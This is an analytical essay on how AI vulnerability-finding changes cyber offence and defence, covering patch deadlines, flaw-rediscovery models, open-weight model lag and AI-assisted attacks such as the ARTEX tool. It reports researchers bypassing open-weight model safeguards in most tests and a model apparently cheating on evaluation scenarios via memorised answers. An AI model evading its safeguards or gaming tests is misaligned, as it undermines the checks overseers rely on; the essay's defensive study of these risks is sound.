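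AI may matter most for flaws that attackers used to ignore. Attackers already exploited the most attractive flaws within days, so saving a few hours barely changes the number of open systems. Even moving an attack from day 5 to day 1 raises the open share only from 89% to 98% in the 30-day model. But if exploits become easy to write, attackers can also use flaws that weren't worth an expert's time. Many of the 381,000 flaws with no known attacks would still be useless to them, because those flaws give little control over a system or affect software that hardly anyone runs.

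### Shorter deadlines and automatic updates

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws faster, partly because AI may shorten the time they have. The new deadlines range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. They depend on whether:

- outsiders can reach the system
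- the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws
- attackers can automate the attack
- a successful attack gives them a lot of control

Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four conditions, and 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. The 180 days end on 7 December. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for the US government, requires suppliers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

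Three days is far shorter than the 43-day median in Verizon's data. But the strictest deadline applies only once CISA knows that someone has exploited the flaw, so it can't protect the first victims. CISA added the vCenter flaw to its catalogue a few days after the attacks began. A three-day deadline would have come too late to protect some agencies if the spies had targeted them, but it would have passed more than a month before the ransomware warning. The directive also requires agencies to check, in certain cases, whether an attacker got in before they installed the fix. It doesn't bind companies, hospitals or local governments, although CISA recommends the approach to everyone.

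Automatic updates don't depend on anyone meeting a deadline. Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, and Microsoft can install some Windows fixes without a restart. But a faulty or malicious update also spreads automatically. NotPetya entered companies through a tampered update, and in July 2024 a faulty one from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Releasing an update to a small group first can catch such errors, but leaves everyone else exposed for longer. That delay is more worthwhile for a hospital's servers than for a web browser, which is easy to repair if an update goes wrong.

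### Choosing which flaws to fix first

If attackers use only about 0.5% of disclosed flaws, a team that could identify those would have far fewer to fix. A flaw's type gives some indication of whether attackers will use it. In Microsoft's data, flaws that let an outsider run code on a server make up 20% of all disclosed flaws but 37% of exploited ones. Flaws that only crash or block a system make up 16% of disclosed flaws but 7% of exploited ones.

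Some Qualys customers use such clues to fix likely targets before CISA lists them. In 2025 they closed 63.7 million copies of flaws this way, 30% more than the year before. The total number of copies grew even faster, so the share they closed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

AI could also make these predictions less reliable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's test as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of them and built a full exploit for at least one that Microsoft had called unlikely. Those ratings reflect what human researchers find difficult, so Microsoft may need to revise them as similar models spread. It would still make sense to start by fixing the systems that outsiders can reach, whether a human or an AI writes the exploit.

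### Protecting systems without a fix

An owner who can't install a fix can often make the flaw harder to reach, for example by taking the system off the public internet, turning off the faulty feature, or adding a firewall rule that blocks the attack. Large providers can apply such rules for all their customers within hours, according to CERT-EU. The owner then has to test the protection, because a rule that blocks one version of an attack may let a slightly different one through.

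The obvious step for vCenter was to let only trusted administrators' machines connect to it. This would have stopped an attack from the open internet but not one from an intruder already inside the network. Dividing the network into sections can limit what such an intruder reaches next.

Patch statistics usually leave out these protections, so they can overstate the danger. Detectify accepts that some flaws in its backlog may be behind other defences, or on systems that the owner is about to retire. A company could deliberately leave such a flaw open and be reasonably safe, or it could have forgotten about the flaw, and an outside scan can't always show which.

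Software makers can also make whole types of flaw harder to exploit. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in languages such as Rust, which prevent many memory errors, and using hardware defences that block common kinds of exploit. These measures help against undiscovered flaws, but they take years and do little for equipment already in use. Owners of old devices that will never get an update can realistically only isolate or replace them.

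## Does finding more flaws leave attackers with fewer?

Fixing a flaw deprives attackers of it only if they had found it or were going to. If they would never have found it, the fix can do harm, because it reveals the flaw while many machines are still unpatched. Rescorla raised this problem in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* in 2004, when people did most of the searching. He concluded that the evidence did not show the search was worth the effort.

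### Rescorla's doubt

Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, the vendor publishes a fix and attackers exploit the machines that haven't installed it. Call the cost of those public attacks C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is also a period of secret attacks, which cost C_priv, before anyone notices and the vendor publishes a fix. A researcher who keeps quiet risks both costs, but only if an attacker finds the same flaw, which has probability p. So reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

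p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

p has to be above 50% if the secret attacks would do as much damage as the public ones, and above 91% if they would do a tenth as much.

Rescorla thought p was small. He assumed that people find flaws in roughly random order, so if a program has a huge number of them, two searchers will rarely find the same one. Discoveries also wouldn't slow down as people found more. He looked at published flaws in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear slowdown in any. The most favourable reading of his wider data was that half the flaws in a program are found in about 2.5 years. He argued that even this rate might not justify searching for flaws, because people would rather suffer an attack later than sooner.

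Rescorla made an exception to his conclusion for research into new types of flaw and into automatic discovery. He also noted that faster patching would lower C_pub and make disclosure more attractive. A reader objected that the bugs he found were usually ones that others were likely to find too, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study.

### How often do two people find the same flaw?

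A year later, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, by Ozment, gave the first count of rediscovered flaws, based on Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of the 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. The true rate was probably higher, because almost nobody reports a flaw again once the fix has been released.

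Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, did the same for a much larger set of mostly high-severity flaws.

| Software | Flaws | Found by more than one party | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first. The OpenSSL figure is probably too low. Two teams found its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other, but the project's records list only one of them.

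These counts can also be too high. Herr and colleagues corrected their first version because some of Chrome's "duplicates" were repeat reports from one person or from Google's own automated testing. Removing such errors and adding newly available records lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, found a much lower rate. It used a private collection of zero-day exploits, so the flaws were ones that somebody had kept secret in order to use them. Herr and colleagues report that, on average, other people found and published only 5.76% of the flaws within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though according to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted at least a decade. Severe flaws did not become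 public any sooner than minor ones.

The studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. Many researchers search for flaws in Chrome and Android, and Herr and colleagues counted only flaws that someone had already reported. The flaws RAND studied may have been harder to find, or in software that fewer people were checking.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that RAND measured the wrong thing for the debate about government secrecy under the VEP, the process by which the US government decides whether to disclose a flaw. Critics of secrecy worry that a rival government will find the same flaw and also keep it secret, but RAND counted only flaws that became public. RAND's measure does suit the question of whether defenders can use up an attacker's stock of flaws, because a vendor can fix a flaw only after someone on the defending side finds it.

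A low annual rate still adds up. If 5.76% of an attacker's flaws became public every year, about 26% would be public after five years, and the NSA used EternalBlue in secret for at least that long. As a small check on this, Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers leaked, one had already turned up in other people's attacks and been patched. They warn against reading much into this, since outsiders don't know how typical those five were.

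### Do programs run out of flaws?

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered Rescorla's other claim, that the stock of flaws barely shrinks. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, over 7.5 years and 15 versions. They used the source code's history to work out when the developers had introduced each of 140 flaws.

Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the gaps between reports suggested that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them.

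Ozment and Rescorla disagree partly about data. Rescorla relied on a public database that often listed only recent versions of a program as affected, so old flaws could look new. But Ozment concedes that this error makes flaws seem to run out faster than they do, so it can't explain why Rescorla saw so little decline. OpenBSD may have been better maintained than the systems Rescorla chose. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking, so a fall in reports might also mean searchers had lost interest.

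In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both programs became more secure with time, but today's developers don't necessarily write safer code than their predecessors. The evidence therefore favours Ozment and Schechter's view of old code, at least in well-maintained projects.

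### Duplicate findings by AI

AI could make rediscovery much more common. The first reason Ozment listed for two people finding the same flaw was that they use similar tools, and thousands of people now search code with a handful of models.

The 2026 data show signs of this. OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that searches code for flaws, independently flagged the code behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a common networking program. Garrity's audit also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

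The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger don't count as rediscovery, because they match Anthropic's own findings. Counting them would repeat, with AI, the mistake that Herr and colleagues had to correct. The duplicates do suggest that repeated runs of similar models find the same flaws again. But they don't measure how often an attacker and a defender would find the same flaw, and no one can check that against a list because attackers don't publish one.

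### A model of what attackers keep

Suppose a program has N flaws. Attackers find a share a of them, and defenders, searching independently, find and fix a share d. Because the searches are independent, defenders fix the same share of the attackers' flaws as of all the others. The attackers keep the rest:

flaws left to attackers = N × a × (1 − d)

In this model, d is the rediscovery rate for attackers, meaning the share of the flaws they find that defenders also find. At Herr and colleagues' figure of 12.7%, attackers would keep 87% of their finds. The next table shows the results for a program with 1,000 flaws when both sides are equally good at searching. All the shares are illustrative.

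| Share each side finds | Attackers find | Defenders fix the same flaw | Left to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 25% | 250 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 75% | 750 | 562.5 | 187.5 |
| 99% | 990 | 980.1 | 9.9 |

If both sides find the same share s of the flaws, attackers keep N(s − s²) of them, which is highest when s is 50%. So a tool that helps both sides equally first increases the number of flaws attackers can use and later reduces it. At 75% the number is already falling, but it is still 19 times what it was at 1%. It returns to 9.9, its value at 1%, only when both sides find 99%.

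The model assumes that the two searches are independent, which is unlikely. Attackers who run the same AI model on the same code may find only flaws that defenders have already fixed, which leaves them with none to use. But attackers can deliberately search where defenders haven't. Some did this with fuzzing (testing software with unusual inputs), concentrating on code that the public fuzzing projects didn't reach.

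As both sides find more flaws, it gets harder for attackers to find ones the defenders miss. In a program with 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 1%, the attackers could avoid all overlap and keep all ten of theirs. If each side finds 75%, their finds add up to 1,500, so at least 500 flaws must be found by both. The attackers then keep at most 250, wherever they look.

Timing matters as much as overlap, because d counts only flaws that defenders fix before attackers use them. By November, open-source maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If both sides find 75% of flaws but defenders have fixed only one in eight of those they found, d is about 9%, and attackers keep about 680 flaws instead of 187.5.

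Attackers can still use a fixed flaw against machines that haven't installed the fix. With the 30-day half-life used earlier, 12.5% of systems are still open after 90 days. If defenders had fixed 750 flaws, that would be as bad as leaving about 94 of them open on every machine, provided attackers could exploit them all. This is the harm Rescorla calls C_pub. AI raises C_pub when it makes fixes easier to turn into exploits, which weakens the case for disclosure. But it also raises p when it makes two searchers more likely to find the same flaw, and that strengthens the case.

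The number of possible attacks also depends on how many flaws each attack needs. One good flaw in the right program may be enough for a worm, but many modern attacks need a chain of several flaws, and fixing any of them breaks the chain. If each flaw independently has a 75% chance of being fixed, only about 1.6% of three-flaw chains survive (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Attackers with spare flaws can sometimes repair a broken chain, so the real advantage to defenders is smaller than that.

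### Two published models

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, reached a similar result for conflict in general. They modelled how ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws change when attackers and defenders both invest more. In both models, increasing investment helps attackers while investment is low and helps defenders once it is high. They expected AI to matter partly because it multiplies abilities that both sides already have, which works like extra investment.

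The models in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) suggest that getting better at finding flaws could help attackers more than defenders. They also suggest that automating exploit-writing helps attackers more than automating patch-writing helps defenders. Installing patches faster could matter more than either.

These results are compatible. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the eventual result of a long build-up on both sides, while Lohn and Jackson look at particular improvements and include the race between patches and exploits. In the simple model above, a defender who can't install fixes has a low d no matter how good the search is, and so never reaches the part of the curve where more searching helps. Because fixes are slow now, Lohn and Jackson's models are the better guide to the next year or two.

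### From sparse to dense search

The optimistic argument is that AI will take both sides past the peak. Human experts are scarce and the amount of code is enormous, so attackers and defenders have each examined only a small part of it. They rarely find the same flaws, as RAND's 5.76% suggests, so attackers keep most of what they find. Fuzzing did little to change this because somebody has to set it up for each program, and many important programs have little coverage.

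An AI model can read almost any code with little preparation, so defenders could use one to find most of the flaws. They can also search new code before releasing it, which attackers can't do. If defenders did this everywhere, attackers would have few zero-days left to find.

One advocate of this view guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and other methods, found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. He reasons that a severe flaw is often easy to spot once somebody reads the right code, even if it is hard to exploit, and that nobody had checked most of this code for flaws before. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws in those programs as Mythos did. He still expects 2026 and 2027 to be rough, because every published fix reveals a flaw that attackers can use against people who are slow to install it.

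His figure is a personal estimate. Ozment and Schechter estimated that 67.6% of OpenBSD's flaws had been found after 7.5 years of mostly human searching. Matching that in a few months across many programs would be extraordinary but plausible, given how many more hours of searching an AI model can do.

### Stronger models and new code

The number of flaws found in one search can be a poor guide to how many remain. In Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6's search found 22 vulnerabilities, and testing with Mythos then led to 271 fixes. Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time, so the change of model may not explain the whole increase. GPT-6 Astra later found two zero-days during a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine, even though people had been looking for flaws there for years.

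Curl fits the optimistic view better. In November, months after Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, another Anthropic scan found five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. This is what one would expect if most of the severe flaws were gone and many small ones remained. But few programs have been checked as much as curl.

The advocate of dense search acknowledges some exceptions. Race conditions, in which a program fails only when two events happen in an unlucky order, are hard to see by reading code, as are some memory errors and weaknesses in the design of encryption protocols. A later model that was much better at finding these could uncover new flaws in code that seemed fully searched.

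New code also refills the stock. Suppose (again as an illustration) that developers add 100 flaws to a program every year, and that at the end of each year defenders find and fix a share r of everything present. The number left after each year's search settles at

100 × (1 − r) / r

If developers add 100 flaws a year and defenders remove 10% of the total each year, about 900 eventually remain. If defenders remove 75%, about 33 do. Thorough searching therefore keeps the number small, but defenders have to continue for as long as developers keep changing the program. In OpenBSD, developers had changed or added up to 39% of the code by the end of the study, and 53 of the 140 flaws were in code added after the first version studied. If AI also leads people to write far more code, they will add more than 100 flaws a year unless they search the code before release.

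### Flaws outside the code

A search of source code can't find weaknesses specific to one organisation's network, such as the stolen password and poorly protected portal at Change Healthcare. A vendor can fix a flaw in Windows for everyone at once, but each company has to find and correct its own careless settings, which come back as staff and equipment change.

For mistakes in live systems, every organisation has its own N and d, so the world can't bring down a single N together. d may be close to zero at a small hospital even while it is high at Google. Attackers with AI agents can search thousands of such networks that weren't worth an expert's time before. Even the advocate of dense search expects these intrusions to remain a serious problem after zero-days become scarce.

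For abandoned devices that no longer get updates, d stays at zero however thorough the search is.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture-recapture can estimate what share of a program's flaws a search has found. The method comes from biology, where researchers mark some fish, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. With software, two teams search the same version of a program and compare their lists to see how many flaws appear on both.

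Suppose one search finds 120 flaws, another finds 100, and 60 are on both lists. The second search found half of the first team's flaws (60 of 120). If it was equally likely to find any flaw, it also found about half of all the flaws in the program. Its 100 finds are then half the total:

N = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

The two searches found 160 different flaws between them, so about 40 remain.

The estimate is too low if the searches resemble each other. The program might have 400 flaws, half of them race conditions that neither team can find by reading the code. The counts could still be 120, 100 and 60, and the formula would still give 200, which leaves out all the race conditions. Two models trained on similar data, or two runs of one model, are likely to produce this error. If the teams divide the code between them, their lists overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

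The dnsmasq result is a small capture-recapture test. Codex flagged four of six known flaws, which suggests it finds about two thirds of flaws. With only six flaws, the true share could be from about 22% to 96%. If another AI tool found the six, even that range may be too optimistic. Planted flaws, as in DARPA's contest, avoid part of the problem because the organiser knows the total, but they may not resemble natural ones.

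A more useful comparison would start with the zero-days that attackers are caught using. For each one, investigators could check whether a defender's AI search had already reported the flaw, or would have found it if run on the old code. Over enough cases, the share already reported and fixed would estimate d for flaws that attackers really use, without assuming that the two sides search alike or independently. The estimate would still leave out zero-days that nobody has caught, which may be the ones defenders are worst at finding.

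## How soon do attackers get the same capability?

According to several estimates from 2026, the best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Many attackers don't wait that long. Some misuse the closed models, and others find a cheaper model good enough.

### Routes to a capable model

The simplest way for attackers to get the same capability is to use an open-weight model, because they can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, and the developer can't recall the model once it is released.

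Attackers can also misuse a commercial service. The company that runs the service can see what customers ask for and close an attacker's account, but it has to notice the attack first.

Some attackers gain access to commercial AI models by stealing keys, the long passwords that software uses to identify itself. In October and November 2026, Amazon's decoy computers recorded a large-scale theft of these keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The thieves used the stolen keys to run models that searched for more keys, so their victims paid for the operation. A key stolen from a vetted defender would be especially valuable because it might come with fewer safeguards.

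Finally, another developer may release a comparable model. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, soon after Claude Mythos Preview did. According to Digital Watch, AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one model family. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulation, as AISI and CAISI noted. The public versions have safeguards that an attacker would have to get past. A government that trains its own model may have no lag, and outsiders wouldn't have its test scores.

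Defenders' head start over a particular attacker therefore ends when the fastest of these routes opens.

### The lag of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. AISI looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between the release dates. It used 70 small tasks, with five attempts at each, and a few simulated networks. Each model got ten attempts at one of these networks, The Last Ones.

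| Open-weight model | On small tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (from Z.ai) | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarised the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, which must be more than seven months on The Last Ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which used different tests, also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

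AISI treated its network results as weaker evidence because they came from only a few networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warned that the estimate didn't predict how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and estimates of how far it lags behind the best closed models depend on the skill tested. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compare its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four to five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that it was right to restrict Mythos. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are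 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's index of cyber tests to estimate that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos.

Irregular's tests suggest a longer lag, of about eight months, for multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios, a pattern that Irregular first saw among closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Memorised code may have inflated GLM-5.3's scores.

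At the current pace, a model a few months behind the best one is much less capable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks 55% as long as the best model can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks 36% as long (2^(−L/4.7) for a lag of L months).

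Lower prices partly make up for this. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one Opus attempt. Extra attempts help if a model succeeds occasionally, as Kimi K3 did in one of its ten tries, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

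The safeguards on these models do little to stop attackers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same methods all failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

### Documented attacks

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably backed by the Chinese state, and reported it in November. AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. In May 2026, Google reported that criminals had developed a zero-day exploit with the help of AI.

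The best-documented recent cases involve ARTEX, an open-source tool that lets a language model attack computers with little human help. Its developer says it was meant for authorised security testing. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates its release to July 2026 and the first known attacks to August. Both criminals and governments have used it, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026).

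In one set of attacks, ARTEX users stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they attacked customers of a ConnectWise backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 further accounts. In some break-ins, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The security company CrowdStrike says a Chinese group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, according to The Vanguard USA.

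ARTEX's developer took the code offline on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still spreading. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 installations on the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers. Otto (2026) reported in *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* that the FBI has since begun a 90-day campaign to help organisations defend themselves. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions other recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

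These attacks show that AI lets small groups hit many targets quickly. The known damage from them is still far less than the Change Healthcare attack caused.

### Why so much goes unseen

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a 2026 essay, examines six sources of evidence about attackers' use of AI. The clearest is AI companies' records of what customers ask their models to do. Anthropic found the 2025 spying campaign this way. But these records don't cover attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' models, so no single company sees the whole attack.

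The other sources have gaps too:

- Investigators can examine a victim's systems, but they often can't tell whether a person or a model did the work.
- Criminals discuss AI on underground forums, but the most skilled attackers rarely post there, and much of what others write is uninformed.
- Anyone can study the free hacking tools that criminals use, but better-resourced attackers probably have stronger private ones.
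- Cyber evaluations and defenders' own searches for flaws measure what AI can do, but not how often attackers use it.

Companies hold most of this information and can choose what to publish. The essay also cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

The number of known cases can therefore be far below the real number, and the two can even move in opposite directions. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 attacks and victims report 15% of them. If investigators look closely at half of those reports and recognise AI in 30% of the ones they examine, they would record about 22 cases. If attackers then doubled their use but switched to models on their own machines, investigators might recognise AI in only 10% of the reports they examine and record 15 cases.

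Known cases also overrepresent careless attackers. The FBI's account of which models ARTEX users prefer comes from installations that investigators could examine, and a skilled spy agency is less likely to leave one exposed. The small number of sightings is therefore weak evidence either way about how common hidden use is.

### How much of the head start is left?

Defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix before attackers can find it with a similar model. For a given flaw and a given system:

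time to spare = lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

Suppose finding a flaw takes one month, fixing it takes two, and installing the fix takes three. A six-month lag would then leave defenders no time to spare. Those who get the model late, as Glasswing's second group did by about two months, would have less than six months.

| Lag | Time to spare with immediate access | Time to spare with access two months late |
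|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 months | −4 months |
| 6 months | 0 | −2 months |
| 8 months | 2 months | 0 |

If the number is negative, its size is how long attackers could use a comparable model to find the flaw and exploit it in systems that are still vulnerable. They might not find it, or might not be interested in those systems. Attackers also need time to adopt a new tool, which gives defenders a little longer, but they adopted ARTEX in only about a month.

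Many actual repairs take longer than the ones in the example. Most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by late May were still unfixed in early September, after GLM-5.3 had been released. If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos at building exploits, as Anthropic claims, defenders lost their head start on most of those flaws before a fix was available.

The head start can end even earlier, when the maintainer publishes the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model built attacks that worked on six recent Firefox releases, and one such attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Anyone who visited the attacker's web page could have lost files and saved passwords.

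In the six-month example, the fix becomes public after three months. An attacker with a model like GLM-5.3 could start work then, so systems would be exposed throughout the three months it takes to install the fix. Faster installation and less delay between publishing a fix and sending it to users would shorten that period, but finding flaws sooner would not.

### Does restricting a model lengthen the lag?

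Restricting a model delays attackers who would have used it through the developer's service. It may also slow rival developers who would have trained their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's blocking of advanced hacking requests could explain this. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, of training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Because of the blocking, those answers would contain little about building exploits. If this explanation is right, blocking such answers lengthens the lag before attackers get the same capability.

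The effect may not be large. GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of Kimi K3 and appears to be much better at building exploits. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, about the same as AISI's later figure for hacking. If blocked answers were a serious obstacle, open models should lag further behind in hacking than they do in general. The comparison is rough because the general figure comes from different, earlier tests. Developers can also train a model on hacking exercises without copying anyone.

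Restricting Mythos probably gained defenders several months against attackers who rely on commercial services. It would have gained them much less time against a government with its own model, and it couldn't stop other developers from catching up.

### Do attackers need the best models?

Attackers' choices suggest that they often don't need the strongest model. On the ARTEX installations that investigators examined, the most common models were from DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of noticeable safeguards. If attackers already have enough ability for the break-ins they want to carry out, withholding the strongest model won't prevent many of those break-ins.

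AI reduces the labour and money an attack requires, so it is only partly reassuring if, as some argue, attackers lack labour, money or motive more than capability. A small group that once had time for one victim can attack several at once. For ordinary crime, cheap models that work without supervision may therefore increase attacks more than a more capable model that few people can use.

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected attacks to accelerate rather than jump suddenly. As evidence, he pointed out that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. He also argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone using the Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit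 the malicious page.

By 30 October, after a rush of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October", Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because they also increase when defenders find and report more flaws. Lambert's original observation counts against the most alarming predictions, because investigators would be unlikely to miss a disaster even if they missed AI's role in it. But a month or two is a short time to judge by, and attackers may need longer to plan a large attack.

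Hacking ability probably matters more for the largest attacks than for ordinary crime. Few criminals could have built an exploit like EternalBlue, so a model that makes such exploits easy to build removes an obstacle to another worm.

Many attackers would still have reasons not to release a destructive worm. Ransomware groups want payment, and victims have no reason to pay if the worm destroys their files for good. Governments have to consider retaliation. But NotPetya showed that at least one government would release such a worm, and as more groups become able to build one, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to release it.

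## Has exploitation fallen since defenders gained access?

Attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws that large American software companies published after getting Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but there is no clear sign that the number of exploited flaws fell. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a November preprint, compared members of Project Glasswing with companies that couldn't join. Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication yet.

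### How the comparison works

A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of Mythos from everything else that changed in 2026, such as better public models. The difference-in-differences method uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway. In an invented example, firms with access published 100 flaws a month before the launch and 250 afterwards, while firms without access went from 20 to 25. Publications by firms without access rose by a quarter, so the firms with access would probably have reached about 125 without Mythos. They published twice that, and the method attributes the doubling to access.

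This works only if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They don't have to be the same size, because Mosk compares proportional growth:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of flaws published in a given month for a firm's products. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more flaws than most. The month effect accounts for changes that affect all firms. β measures the effect of access.

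Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. The 13 firms with access are Glasswing's twelve launch partners, which gained it in April 2026, and IBM, which gained it in May. Mosk mainly compares them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could have joined Glasswing. The main estimate covers October 2025 to September 2026.

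### Disclosures more than doubled

Mosk estimates β at 0.784, which means firms with access published about 120% more flaws than they otherwise would have (e^0.784 is about 2.2). These firms had averaged 29 flaws a month each, so the increase is about 36 a month per firm. High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their expected number.

The estimate passed several checks. When Mosk treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. The two groups' trends didn't differ significantly before the partners got the model. The estimated rise was still at least 100% when any one firm was left out.

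The size of the effect is less certain. Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones, such as Oracle and Intel, and found a rise of only about 40%, which was borderline statistically significant. That comparison stops in May because some of the 26 may have joined Glasswing in June, so it leaves out the largest increases, which came later. Mosk also allowed for a separate change in February, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to the public, and this lowered the estimated effect of Mythos to about 63%. That estimate is probably too low, since the launch partners were already using Mythos in March.

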